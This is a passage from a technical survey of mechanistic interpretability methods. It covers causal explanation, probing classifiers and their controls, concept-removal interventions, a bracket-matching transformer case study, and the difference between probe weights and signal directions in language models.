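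They then define what makes such an explanation good. An account of a network is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful, over a stated range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's activations. This excludes a stand-in that produces the same outputs through different intermediate values.

Taken literally, though, the definition is too weak, because it covers activations on inputs but not interventions. In the earlier case where the two-bit network receives only inputs with $a$ and $b$ equal, the account "copy both bits, then output the second stored number" matches every activation at every layer, and every output. But as in the barometer example, the account is wrong about the cause, as flipping the first stored number would show. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe explanatory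 faithfulness as a match in causal structure at each stage. That stronger version should be used instead, because it rules this account out.

They also argue that successful prediction is evidence of a true explanation. Philosophers often defend the reality of electrons by saying that it would be a miracle if physics predicted so much while being badly wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning to neural networks. If an account predicts the activations well at every layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses them to represent something, it would be a strange coincidence if the account were not at least roughly right. But the argument is only as strong as the tests, because a false account can predict perfectly without any luck, as it does in the example with equal bits.

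### From an effect to a role

Even with interventions, a researcher can show that a component matters without learning what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat this as one of several gaps between an observation and a claim about mechanism, and use examples from neuroscience to show how people overlook them. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain makes the bird's singing break down at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect exaggerates the region's own contribution.

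When a researcher disables an attention head, a component of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, later components partly compensate, by different amounts on different inputs. Anyone who looked only at the output would therefore underestimate what the head normally does.

Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say what operation they think a component performs, and to derive from this where and when the effect of changing it should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. This applies Woodward's idea to experiments. Many such specific predictions are much less likely to all come true by chance than the single prediction that the output will get worse.

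Their example of how to do this well comes from mice. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its frontal cortex stay active in a pattern that predicts the movement. One side might sustain the pattern alone, each side might keep its own copy, or the two might depend on each other. Experimenters briefly silenced one side, and its pattern quickly returned. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the waiting period. It took both experiments to show that either side can maintain the pattern and that the connection between them lets one restore the other.

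Hu and colleagues also caution that the result of an intervention may depend on how the researcher measured it, and that the neuron or direction under study may be the wrong unit of explanation. They therefore suggest checking what stays constant across networks. Algorithms have sometimes remained fairly stable as training continued or networks grew, even when different components carried them out.

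### Accurate but unreadable

A causal model may predict every intervention correctly and still be useless to a person. A complete printout of a network's arithmetic, for example, gets a perfect score on $A$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that a good explanation compresses the computation into terms people can grasp, at a level of precision that suits the purpose. Guaranteeing that a network is safe requires more precision than steering it.

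Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief that such explanations exist the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people could understand everything important about how such a network behaves, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. The weak form is that they could understand most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and they say researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it.

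Their idea of "relatively short" also allows for long explanations. They suggest that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights. If it grew as the square root, a network with a trillion weights would need an explanation with about a million parts. So the interventionist can show that prediction and explanation do not compete in principle, but needs a further fact about networks to show that a person could use a model that does both.

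### States the network never reaches

To find out what an internal variable does, a researcher often has to put the network into a state that no input would produce. The network's behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

A network could store a bit twice and output the first copy, or the second if the first is blank. No ordinary input leaves the first copy blank. If a researcher blanks it, the output stays the same, which wrongly suggests that the network does not use the first copy. If the researcher instead changes it from 0 to 1, the output changes too, which shows that the network does use it on ordinary inputs.

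An interventionist can reply that causal claims always concern things that did not happen, and that both results are true of this network. An engineer who plans to delete the first copy needs to know about the backup, while someone who wants to explain an ordinary output needs the other experiment. Swapping in values that the network produced on real inputs helps, because it keeps each value within its normal range, though the combination may still be new. The objection is a good reason to choose interventions carefully and report them, but not to go back to correlations, which cannot separate two copies that always agree.

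### Several accounts that pass the same tests

Two different causal models may fit all the experiments run so far. Hu and colleagues accept this for single interventions and recommend more interventions, chosen so that the rival models predict different results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and hold that each network has one ideal explanation, based on its learned structure, and that researchers' explanations can approach it.

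Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is a single correct way to divide up a network. The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds, for example, depends on settings that the researcher chooses. Researchers tend to treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the true set. Williams and colleagues argue that biologists don't expect one correct level of description. A neuron's firing can be described as a simple step in one mechanism and also as the product of another mechanism made of ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

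This reply is convincing when the accounts differ only in detail. "Output the first stored number" and a full list of the two-bit network's weights are both correct, so nobody has to choose between them. The reply doesn't help when two accounts imply different results for the same change to the network. At most one of them can be right, and a researcher who wants to repair the network has to find out which.

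## What an accurate probe shows about a network

To explain a network causally, researchers first need candidates for its internal variables, and they often look for them with probes. Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the years when this work flourished and produced a rich catalogue of the information in activations. The two-bit network showed earlier that a network may not use the information a probe decodes. A high probe score can also mislead researchers about what the activation itself contains, because the probe may have done most of the computation.

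To define a probe more exactly, let $R$ be the activation at some layer and $T$ the property of interest. The researcher picks a family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions, such as all linear classifiers. Each function $g$ in the family takes an activation $r$ and gives a probability $g(t \mid r)$ to every possible value $t$ of the property. Training looks for the member of the family with the smallest loss on $n$ labelled activations,

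$$L(g) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 g(t_i \mid r_i),$$

and the researcher then measures the loss or the accuracy on activations held back from training. The loss counts bits of surprise. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 1 loses nothing, and one that gives it a probability of 1/2 loses one bit.

The score therefore depends on $\mathcal{V}$ as well as on the network, and researchers have disagreed for years about how large $\mathcal{V}$ should be.

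### Why an unlimited probe measures the property

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information. If $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left afterwards, then

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - L(g),$$

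where $L(g)$ is the probe's average loss on new data. No probe can get its loss below $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. On this view, the common preference for simple probes is a mistake, and researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complicated.

But a perfect probe would tell them nothing about the network. The activation is a function of the input $X$, so by the data processing inequality it cannot hold more information about the property than the input does. It also cannot hold less, provided that no two inputs produce the same activation, because someone with unlimited computing power could then work backwards from the activation to the input. So

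$$I(T;R) = I(T;X).$$

The proviso is mild. If one ignores rounding, two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same activations, because there are only countably many sentences and activations are lists of real numbers. In BERT, the early language model that Pimentel and colleagues studied, the activation for a single word depends on the whole sentence, so in principle that activation alone identifies the sentence. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it would apply just as well to most networks with random weights.

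In the two-bit network, a flexible probe on the activation $(a, b)$ can learn to classify all four inputs correctly by whether $a$ and $b$ differ. The probe makes this comparison itself, since the network never compares the two bits. Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has merely learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because the two possibilities do not differ in terms of information.

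The researchers' own measurements show that real probes are imperfect. They trained probes to name parts of speech in eleven languages, first from BERT's activations and then from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fastText probe reduced it to 0.39 bits and the BERT probe to 0.23, so context removed only another 0.16 bits. In six of the languages, including Turkish and Finnish, the BERT probe did worse than the fastText probe. This could not happen with perfect probes, because an activation that identifies the whole sentence also identifies the word. The researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, but they still could not extract all the information that the theorem implies is there.

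So a trained probe partly measures how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that many researchers already had this in mind, and recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly. Several attempts to do so appeared at around the same time, and each restricts or penalises the probe.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) test how much a probe can learn without help from linguistic structure. They give each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "run" might always count as an adjective. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

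They trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences of English, using the first layer of ELMo, another early language model:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

For the larger network probe, the difference is $97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$. This probe beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on real tags, and it learns nonsense tags nearly as well as real ones, so its high score is weaker evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech. On a harder task, predicting which word in the sentence each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the nonsense version than on the real one.

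Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags.

This explanation also reveals a weakness in the control task. It is supposed to measure the probe alone, but a probe can only memorise a tag for "run" if it can recognise "run" in the activation. The problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe got 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment had suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues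 object for a different reason. Knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising, since nobody can derive the meaning of each word from a rule, so they see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it.

One proposed control changes the activations instead of the labels, for example by replacing BERT's activations with vectors that ignore context. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is random.

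Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes must have detected something besides position, though another shortcut might explain their success.

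### Counting the effort

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much effort it took to extract the labels from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes that effort in the score. In its setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The better the probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits Alice needs to correct its predictions. But Bob needs the probe too, so the bits used to convey it also count towards the message's length.

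One way to count this cost is to send the labels in blocks. With $K$ possible labels, the first $t_1$ labels cost $\log_2 K$ bits each. Alice and Bob then both train the same probe on what Bob has received so far, and use it to encode the next block, and so on:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Here $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels, $t_i$ for the number of labels sent after $i$ blocks and $\theta_i$ for the weights of the probe trained on those labels. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels and Alice sends the first 10 using 10 bits. If a simple rule connects activations to labels, a probe trained on those 10 might assign a probability of 0.99 to each remaining correct label, so the other 90 would take about 1.3 bits in total. If the labels were random and each was for a new word,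 Alice would need to send all 100 bits.

The other way is to send the weights of the probe directly, more coarsely where precision doesn't matter. Voita and Titov used both methods on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, with a probe of two hidden layers. The figures here are for the method that sends the weights:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Message length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
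|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the nonsense task than on the real one, yet the nonsense took far more bits to send. In the first layer, the accuracies differed by less than six points, but the message lengths differed more than fivefold. The block method gave similar results for that layer, with 96 kilobits for the real task and 515 for the nonsense. Message lengths also stayed stable across ten probe designs, while conclusions based on accuracy did not. This stability is an advantage over selectivity, which researchers can raise or lower by adjusting the probe. Description-length probes remain in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

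Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information itself. They measure how much an activation helps an observer who can only use functions from a stated family $\mathcal{V}$. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ be the lowest average loss that any function in the family can reach when it sees the activation, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing)$ the lowest it can reach without seeing it. The usable information is

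$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family of functions, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted coded message. Deciphering it doesn't change its mutual information with the enemy's plans, but makes it useful to most readers.

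Whether the bits $a$ and $b$ differ is a simple example. A linear classifier that sees $(a,b)$ can do no better than assign each answer a probability of 50%, so the usable information is 0 bits. If a later layer also stores a third number that is 1 exactly when the bits differ, a linear classifier can give the right answer with confidence arbitrarily close to 100%, and the usable information becomes 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. This is a precise version of Alain and Bengio's explanation for why their probes improved with depth. With a small family, researchers can also estimate usable information from a limited sample with a known margin of error, which is notoriously difficult for mutual information.

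### Accuracy against complexity

Complicated probes can learn too much by themselves, but using the simplest probe available doesn't solve the problem. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with codes that only identify each word, in five languages. When they held the probe to very low complexity, the word codes gave the best accuracy on parts of speech, because a very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which these codes provide directly. If accuracy with such a probe were the measure, a list of words would contain more linguistic structure than a trained language model, a result they call nonsensical.

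They therefore plot accuracy against complexity for many probes and keep the frontier, which is the set of probes that no other probe beats on both. A better representation has a higher frontier, and the area under the frontier measures this in one number. The frontiers also showed a problem with the tasks. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and the word codes beat BERT at naming parts of speech at every level of complexity, measured by the size of a linear probe's weights. Looking up each English word's tag in the training data was right 86% of the time, so there was little left for BERT to add.

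They then tried full dependency parsing, which means finding the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. In English, the area was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random vectors. BERT also had the largest area in three of the other four languages, but not in Marathi, which had very little labelled text.

Pimentel and colleagues measured a probe's complexity by the size of its weights, by the number of independent directions it can read, and by how well it memorises shuffled labels. They warn that the choice of measure affects how much linguistic structure a researcher will find. They also point out that a probe's description length depends on which weights the researcher treats as likely in advance, so the researcher can pick assumptions that favour a preferred probe.

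### Whether the limits belong to the network

These methods were all improvements, but none of them tests what information the probed network itself can extract from its activations. Hewitt and Liang's penalty on memorising words need not apply to the network. The message from Alice to Bob measures how quickly a new probe can learn the property, but the layers after the activation are already trained. The usable-information formula makes the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ explicit but leaves it to the researcher.

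A principled choice would be to let the probe compute the functions that later layers can compute. Ivanova and colleagues recommend this when the question is whether those layers could easily use a property. This is realistic for a neural network because researchers know the form of every layer. An attention head begins by multiplying activations by fixed matrices, so a linear probe is a reasonable model of what a single head can pick up directly. It is a poor model of all the remaining layers together, which can compute much more.

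But even a perfectly matched family of probes shows only what functions of that type could extract, and the trained network contains just one of those functions. The output step of the two-bit network is linear, so a linear probe is the right type, yet it still decodes the unused bit $b$. No restriction on the probe could have revealed that the network doesn't use $b$, because any restriction that allows linear functions allows both the probe and the output step. To find out what the network uses, a researcher has to change the activation or examine the weights.

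### Removing what the probe finds

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed judging a property's importance by removing it from the activations and seeing how the network's behaviour changes. A standard way to do this uses linear probes and takes several steps.

First, the researcher trains a linear probe to predict the property from the activations at one layer. For a yes-or-no property, the weights of the probe point in one direction, $w$, which we can take to have length 1. The researcher then deletes whatever part of each activation lies along that direction:

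$$r' = r - (r \cdot w)\,w.$$

The old probe no longer works, but the property may still be readable along another direction. So the researcher trains a new probe on the altered activations, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the altered activations and compares its output with the original. Deleting any directions might change the output for the worse, so a fair test also deletes the same number of random directions for comparison.

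One version of the two-bit network stores $r = (a+b,\ a-b)$ and outputs the average of the two numbers. Probes trained on all four inputs decode both bits without error, with $b$ along $(1,-1)$ and $a$ along $(1,1)$. Deleting the direction for $b$ leaves $(a, a)$, whose average is still $a$, so the output is still correct without $b$. Deleting the direction for $a$ leaves $(b, -b)$, whose average is always 0, so the output is wrong whenever $a$ is 1.

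Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT needs information such as part of speech to predict a missing word. They found that how accurately ordinary probes detected a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected BERT's predictions. Probe accuracy is therefore not a reliable way to rank which properties most affect the network's predictions.

*Much Easier Said Than Done* found a similar mismatch in four image-recognition networks, AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. Linear probes rank highly selective units, which respond strongly to one class of image and little to others, as the most important. Removing these units reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases. Selectivity combined with average activity better predicted the drop in performance. Some of the units that probes select are also ones the network needs, which may explain why probes often seem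 informative.

### What else the removal takes

The bit $b$ could be removed cleanly because the probe was trained on all four inputs. Suppose instead that the two bits always agree in the researcher's data. Then the only activations are $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and a probe for $b$ that keeps its weights small will point along $(1,0)$. Deleting that direction turns both activations into $(0,0)$. The network then outputs 0 even when $a$ is 1, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network uses $b$.

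Correlations cause the error in this case, but *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that the problem is more general. Even in a setup designed to make it as easy as possible to learn only the intended concept's features, the trained probe gave some weight to other features. Removing the probe's direction therefore also removes part of those features, and any drop in performance may come from losing them rather than the concept.

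A removal can also be incomplete. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on completeness, which is how fully they change the target property, and on selectivity, which is how little they change other properties. (This selectivity has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's subtraction.) Because each is easy to achieve at the other's expense, it combines them into a measure of reliability:

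$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}.$$

An intervention that does nothing scores 0 because its completeness is 0, even though it is perfectly selective. One with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 scores 0.64. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same trade-off between completeness and selectivity for methods that go beyond linear directions. A more powerful intervention may remove a property more completely, but it may also change more of what it should leave intact, which makes it hard to say why the network's behaviour changed.

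More recent work has reduced this trade-off but not removed it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares four interventions on Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, using grammar tests. Its own method often changed the target property completely and was also the most reliable of the four, although another method was more selective on one agreement test. So the trade-off seems to depend a good deal on the method, at least when the property is as well defined as grammatical number.

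These scores bring back the earlier problem, because researchers use further probes to check what the intervention changed, and have to choose a family for those probes too. In the earlier example of the activation $(a,b)$, no linear probe can decode whether the bits differ. A check with linear probes would therefore find nothing left to remove, even though a later nonlinear layer could still compute the answer. A removal can be complete only with respect to a particular class of decoders. If the network's behaviour doesn't change after a removal, the network may still be decoding the property in a way the researcher's probes cannot.

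### Three variables in a network that matches brackets

These methods are easier to judge on a task whose relevant variables are fully known. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to know which unclosed bracket was opened most recently, because that one must close first. On pairs of brackets at least 10 positions apart, the networks were right between 98.2% and 100% of the time.

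Sharma and colleagues examined three variables: depth (the number of brackets currently open), distance (how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs), and the top of the stack (the most recent unclosed bracket). They trained probes for depth and distance on the final layer's output. For the top of the stack, they mainly looked at where the second layer's attention goes, which requires no trained probe. A linear probe could also identify this bracket perfectly.

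| Variable | How well they could read it | What they changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Correlation of 0.67 with the true value | Deleted the probe's directions | 0 |
| Distance | Correlation of 0.35 with the true value | Deleted two of the probe's directions | 0 (two random directions: −19.7) |
| Top of the stack | At least 98% of attention goes to the right bracket | Blocked attention to that bracket | −96.7 (a random bracket: −1.4) |

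Deleting eight of the 64 directions at random lowered performance by 48.5 points, while deleting eight that the distance probe had found lowered it by only 1.5. Deleting the probe's directions starts to do substantial damage once 16 are gone, but it remains less harmful than deleting the same number at random until all 64 are deleted.

They also located the step at which the network finds the right bracket. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network predicted the wrong closing one, then copied in activations from a run on the original string. Copying the activation at the closing position had essentially no effect before the second layer's attention step and corrected every prediction after it. Sharma and colleagues note that the perfect score after that step is guaranteed, because the remaining steps repeat the original computation. The informative result is the failure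 before that step, which means the necessary information had not yet reached the closing position.

A similar pattern appeared in simple English sentences where the network had to choose a singular or plural verb. A probe could decode the number of distracting phrases on familiar sentences. Blocking attention from the verb to its subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. In the fourth, the first layer also contributed, and only blocking both its contribution and the verb's attention to the subject made performance collapse.

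Sharma and colleagues conclude that all three bracket variables are decodable but that the network causally uses only the top of the stack. The evidence that it uses the top of the stack is very strong. The evidence that it doesn't use depth and distance is weaker than it looks in the table, because those two variables were tested with a different intervention. When the researchers deleted the direction for the top of the stack, as they had for depth and distance, the effect was much smaller than 96.7 points. Judged by deletion alone, the top of the stack would also have looked fairly unimportant, even though the network clearly uses it.

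The probes read the output of the final layer, after attention has already found the right bracket, so deleting depth there is too late to show whether an earlier step needed it. Sharma and colleagues also deleted the probes' directions from the queries and keys, which the second layer uses to calculate where to attend. Attention to the correct bracket then fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. They infer that the directions probably help to direct attention, but they report no comparison with random directions for this test, and random deletions had been very damaging elsewhere. The distance probe was also poor, with a larger squared error than guessing the average distance every time. The final-layer deletions therefore show that the network can do without the decoded depth and distance in that layer, but whether it uses them earlier is still open.

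Much larger networks show a related mismatch. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on text and images. They computed the direction that separates a model's average activation for text from its average for images, and deleted it while the model worked on text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on navigation puzzles but rose by 5.6 points on logical expressions. Directions of the same kind, computed separately, had the expected effect in eight other models.

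Two of these models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, have separate pathways for understanding images and for generating them. Deleting the direction from the generation pathway reduced performance on spatial problems more than on logical ones, by 16.8 points in BAGEL and 8.0 in Janus-Pro. Probes could also decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but deleting directions there reduced performance on both kinds of problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this pathway is not the "causal handle" for spatial reasoning. That is true if a handle must change spatial reasoning and nothing else. But the spatial information there is mixed up with much that the models need for other tasks, so a general loss of performance cannot show whether they also use it for spatial problems.

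## Why the best classifier can point away from what the network uses

When researchers delete a probe's direction or steer along it, they usually assume that the probe's weights point in the direction the activations move when the property changes. This can be false for a very accurate linear probe, even if the network uses the property and nothing else in the data is correlated with it.

### Two neurons

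Suppose a layer has two neurons. A variable $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $n$ is an unrelated quantity, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4. The neurons hold

$$h_1 = z + n, \qquad h_2 = n.$$

To someone who wants to know $z$, $n$ is noise, though the network may need it for something else.

The best probe on the first neuron alone predicts $+1$ whenever $h_1$ is positive. It is wrong when $n$ has the opposite sign to $z$ and is larger in magnitude. This requires $n$ to deviate by more than half a standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens about 31% of the time. A probe on the second neuron alone is wrong half the time. But $h_1 - h_2 = z$, so a probe on both neurons with weights $(1,-1)$ is always right. The best probe therefore gives as much weight to a neuron with no information about $z$ as to the one that has it.

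When $z$ changes from $-1$ to $+1$ and $n$ stays the same, the first neuron's activation rises by 2 and the second's does not change. The signal direction is therefore $(1,0)$, which is 45 degrees from the best read-out.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example of this kind, in which one channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and the other picks up only the heartbeat. An engineer who wants to decode the signal needs the weights $(1,-1)$. A surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs to know where the signal is, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the weights. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the signal as to the channel that contains it.

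### The read-out and the signal in general

Let the activation be $h = a z + \varepsilon$, where $a$ is the signal direction and $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to $z$. The noise has a covariance matrix $N$, which lists how strongly the noise in each pair of neurons varies together. A linear probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot h = (w \cdot a)\,z + w \cdot \varepsilon.$$

The best weights make the signal as large as possible relative to the noise, so they maximise

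$$\frac{(w \cdot a)^2}{w^\top N w}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that $Nw$ must be a multiple of $a$, and so

$$w \propto N^{-1} a.$$

If the noise is normally distributed, no classifier, linear or not, makes fewer errors than this one. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds this same direction given unlimited data. The probe points along the signal if the noise is equally strong in every neuron and uncorrelated between neurons. Otherwise it tilts away from the signal to cancel noise.

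The tilt is easy to undo. Since $z$ has variance 1, the covariance of the activations themselves is $\Sigma = a a^\top + N$. Multiplying the read-out $w = N^{-1}a$ by it gives

$$\Sigma w = a\,(a \cdot w) + N w = (a \cdot w + 1)\,a,$$

which is the signal direction up to scale.

In the two-neuron example $N$ has no inverse, because both neurons carry exactly the same noise. But $\Sigma^{-1}a$ points the same way as $N^{-1}a$ whenever both exist, and here it still works:

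$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A researcher can apply this correction without knowing $a$ or $N$, because $\Sigma w$ is the covariance of each neuron's activation with the probe's output. For the standard linear classifier that Haufe and colleagues analyse, the corrected direction equals the average activation in one class minus the average in the other. They conclude that combining channels in such a classifier improves prediction but is no more useful for interpretation than examining each channel separately.

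They tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, where they knew the true signal direction. The weights from plain logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with it. Penalties that favour few or small weights raised this to 0.65 and 0.76, while the correction raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99, whichever of these weights it was applied to. A probe with only a few nonzero weights may therefore be reading a signal spread over many neurons, which matters to researchers who prefer simple probes because they seem easier to interpret. Neuroscientists still use the correction, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

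### What the next layer computes

The signal direction shows where the network stores $z$, but a later layer could compute $h_1 - h_2$. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that attention heads and the final output step of a transformer read activations through linear maps, so weights of $(1,-1)$ are possible there. A network with those weights would use the second neuron to find $z$. Setting that neuron to zero would leave the later layer with $z+n$, and its error rate would rise from 0 to 31%.

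So a network could use the same two neurons in different ways even when their activations are the same, and no analysis of the activations alone can show which way it uses them.

Suppose a researcher tries to turn $z=-1$ into $z=+1$. Moving along the signal direction means adding $(2,0)$. Moving along the read-out until the probe's output changes from $-1$ to $+1$ means adding $(1,-1)$. The effect depends on what the later layer computes:

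| Later layer computes | Change after adding $(2,0)$ | Change after adding $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1 - h_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $h_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| $h_1 + h_2$ | 2 | 0 |

Adding $(2,0)$ produces exactly the activation the layer would have had if $z$ had been $+1$, so it is the right intervention whatever the later layers compute. Adding $(1,-1)$ also changes $z$ to $+1$, but it lowers $n$ by 1, which may disturb anything that depends on $n$.

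The difference also matters when removing information about $z$. Deleting the direction $(1,-1)$ leaves both neurons equal to $n + z/2$, so a new probe could still partly recover $z$. Deleting $(1,0)$ removes $z$ completely.

### Truth directions in a language model

Marks and Tegmark compared the two kinds of direction on LLaMA-2, a family of language models from 2023. They collected simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and recorded the activations at the end of each statement. They found one direction by logistic regression and the other by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

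To test these directions, they gave the model statements about the meanings of Spanish words and had it label each one true or false. While it did so, they shifted its activations along one of the directions, just far enough that the matching probe would score the average false statement like the average true one, or the reverse. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. With directions found from statements about cities, the effects were:

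| Model and shift | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, false to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 13 billion weights, true to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 70 billion weights, false to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 70 billion weights, true to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the gap in the smaller model. The difference of means had the larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons across five sets of training statements. All three exceptions came from shifting the larger model from true to false.

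In the smaller model, the later layers evidently do not compute what the logistic-regression probe computes. If they did, the probe's direction would have worked far better. The choice of direction mattered much less in the larger model, so the size of the problem varies between networks.

A direction computed as a difference of means can change a network's answers about truth without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark computed one such direction from passages of ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, without using any true or false statements. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Yet the direction shifted the smaller model's answers about false Spanish statements towards true, with an effect of 0.70. This may be because being true and being probable text had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements.

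### One direction for both jobs

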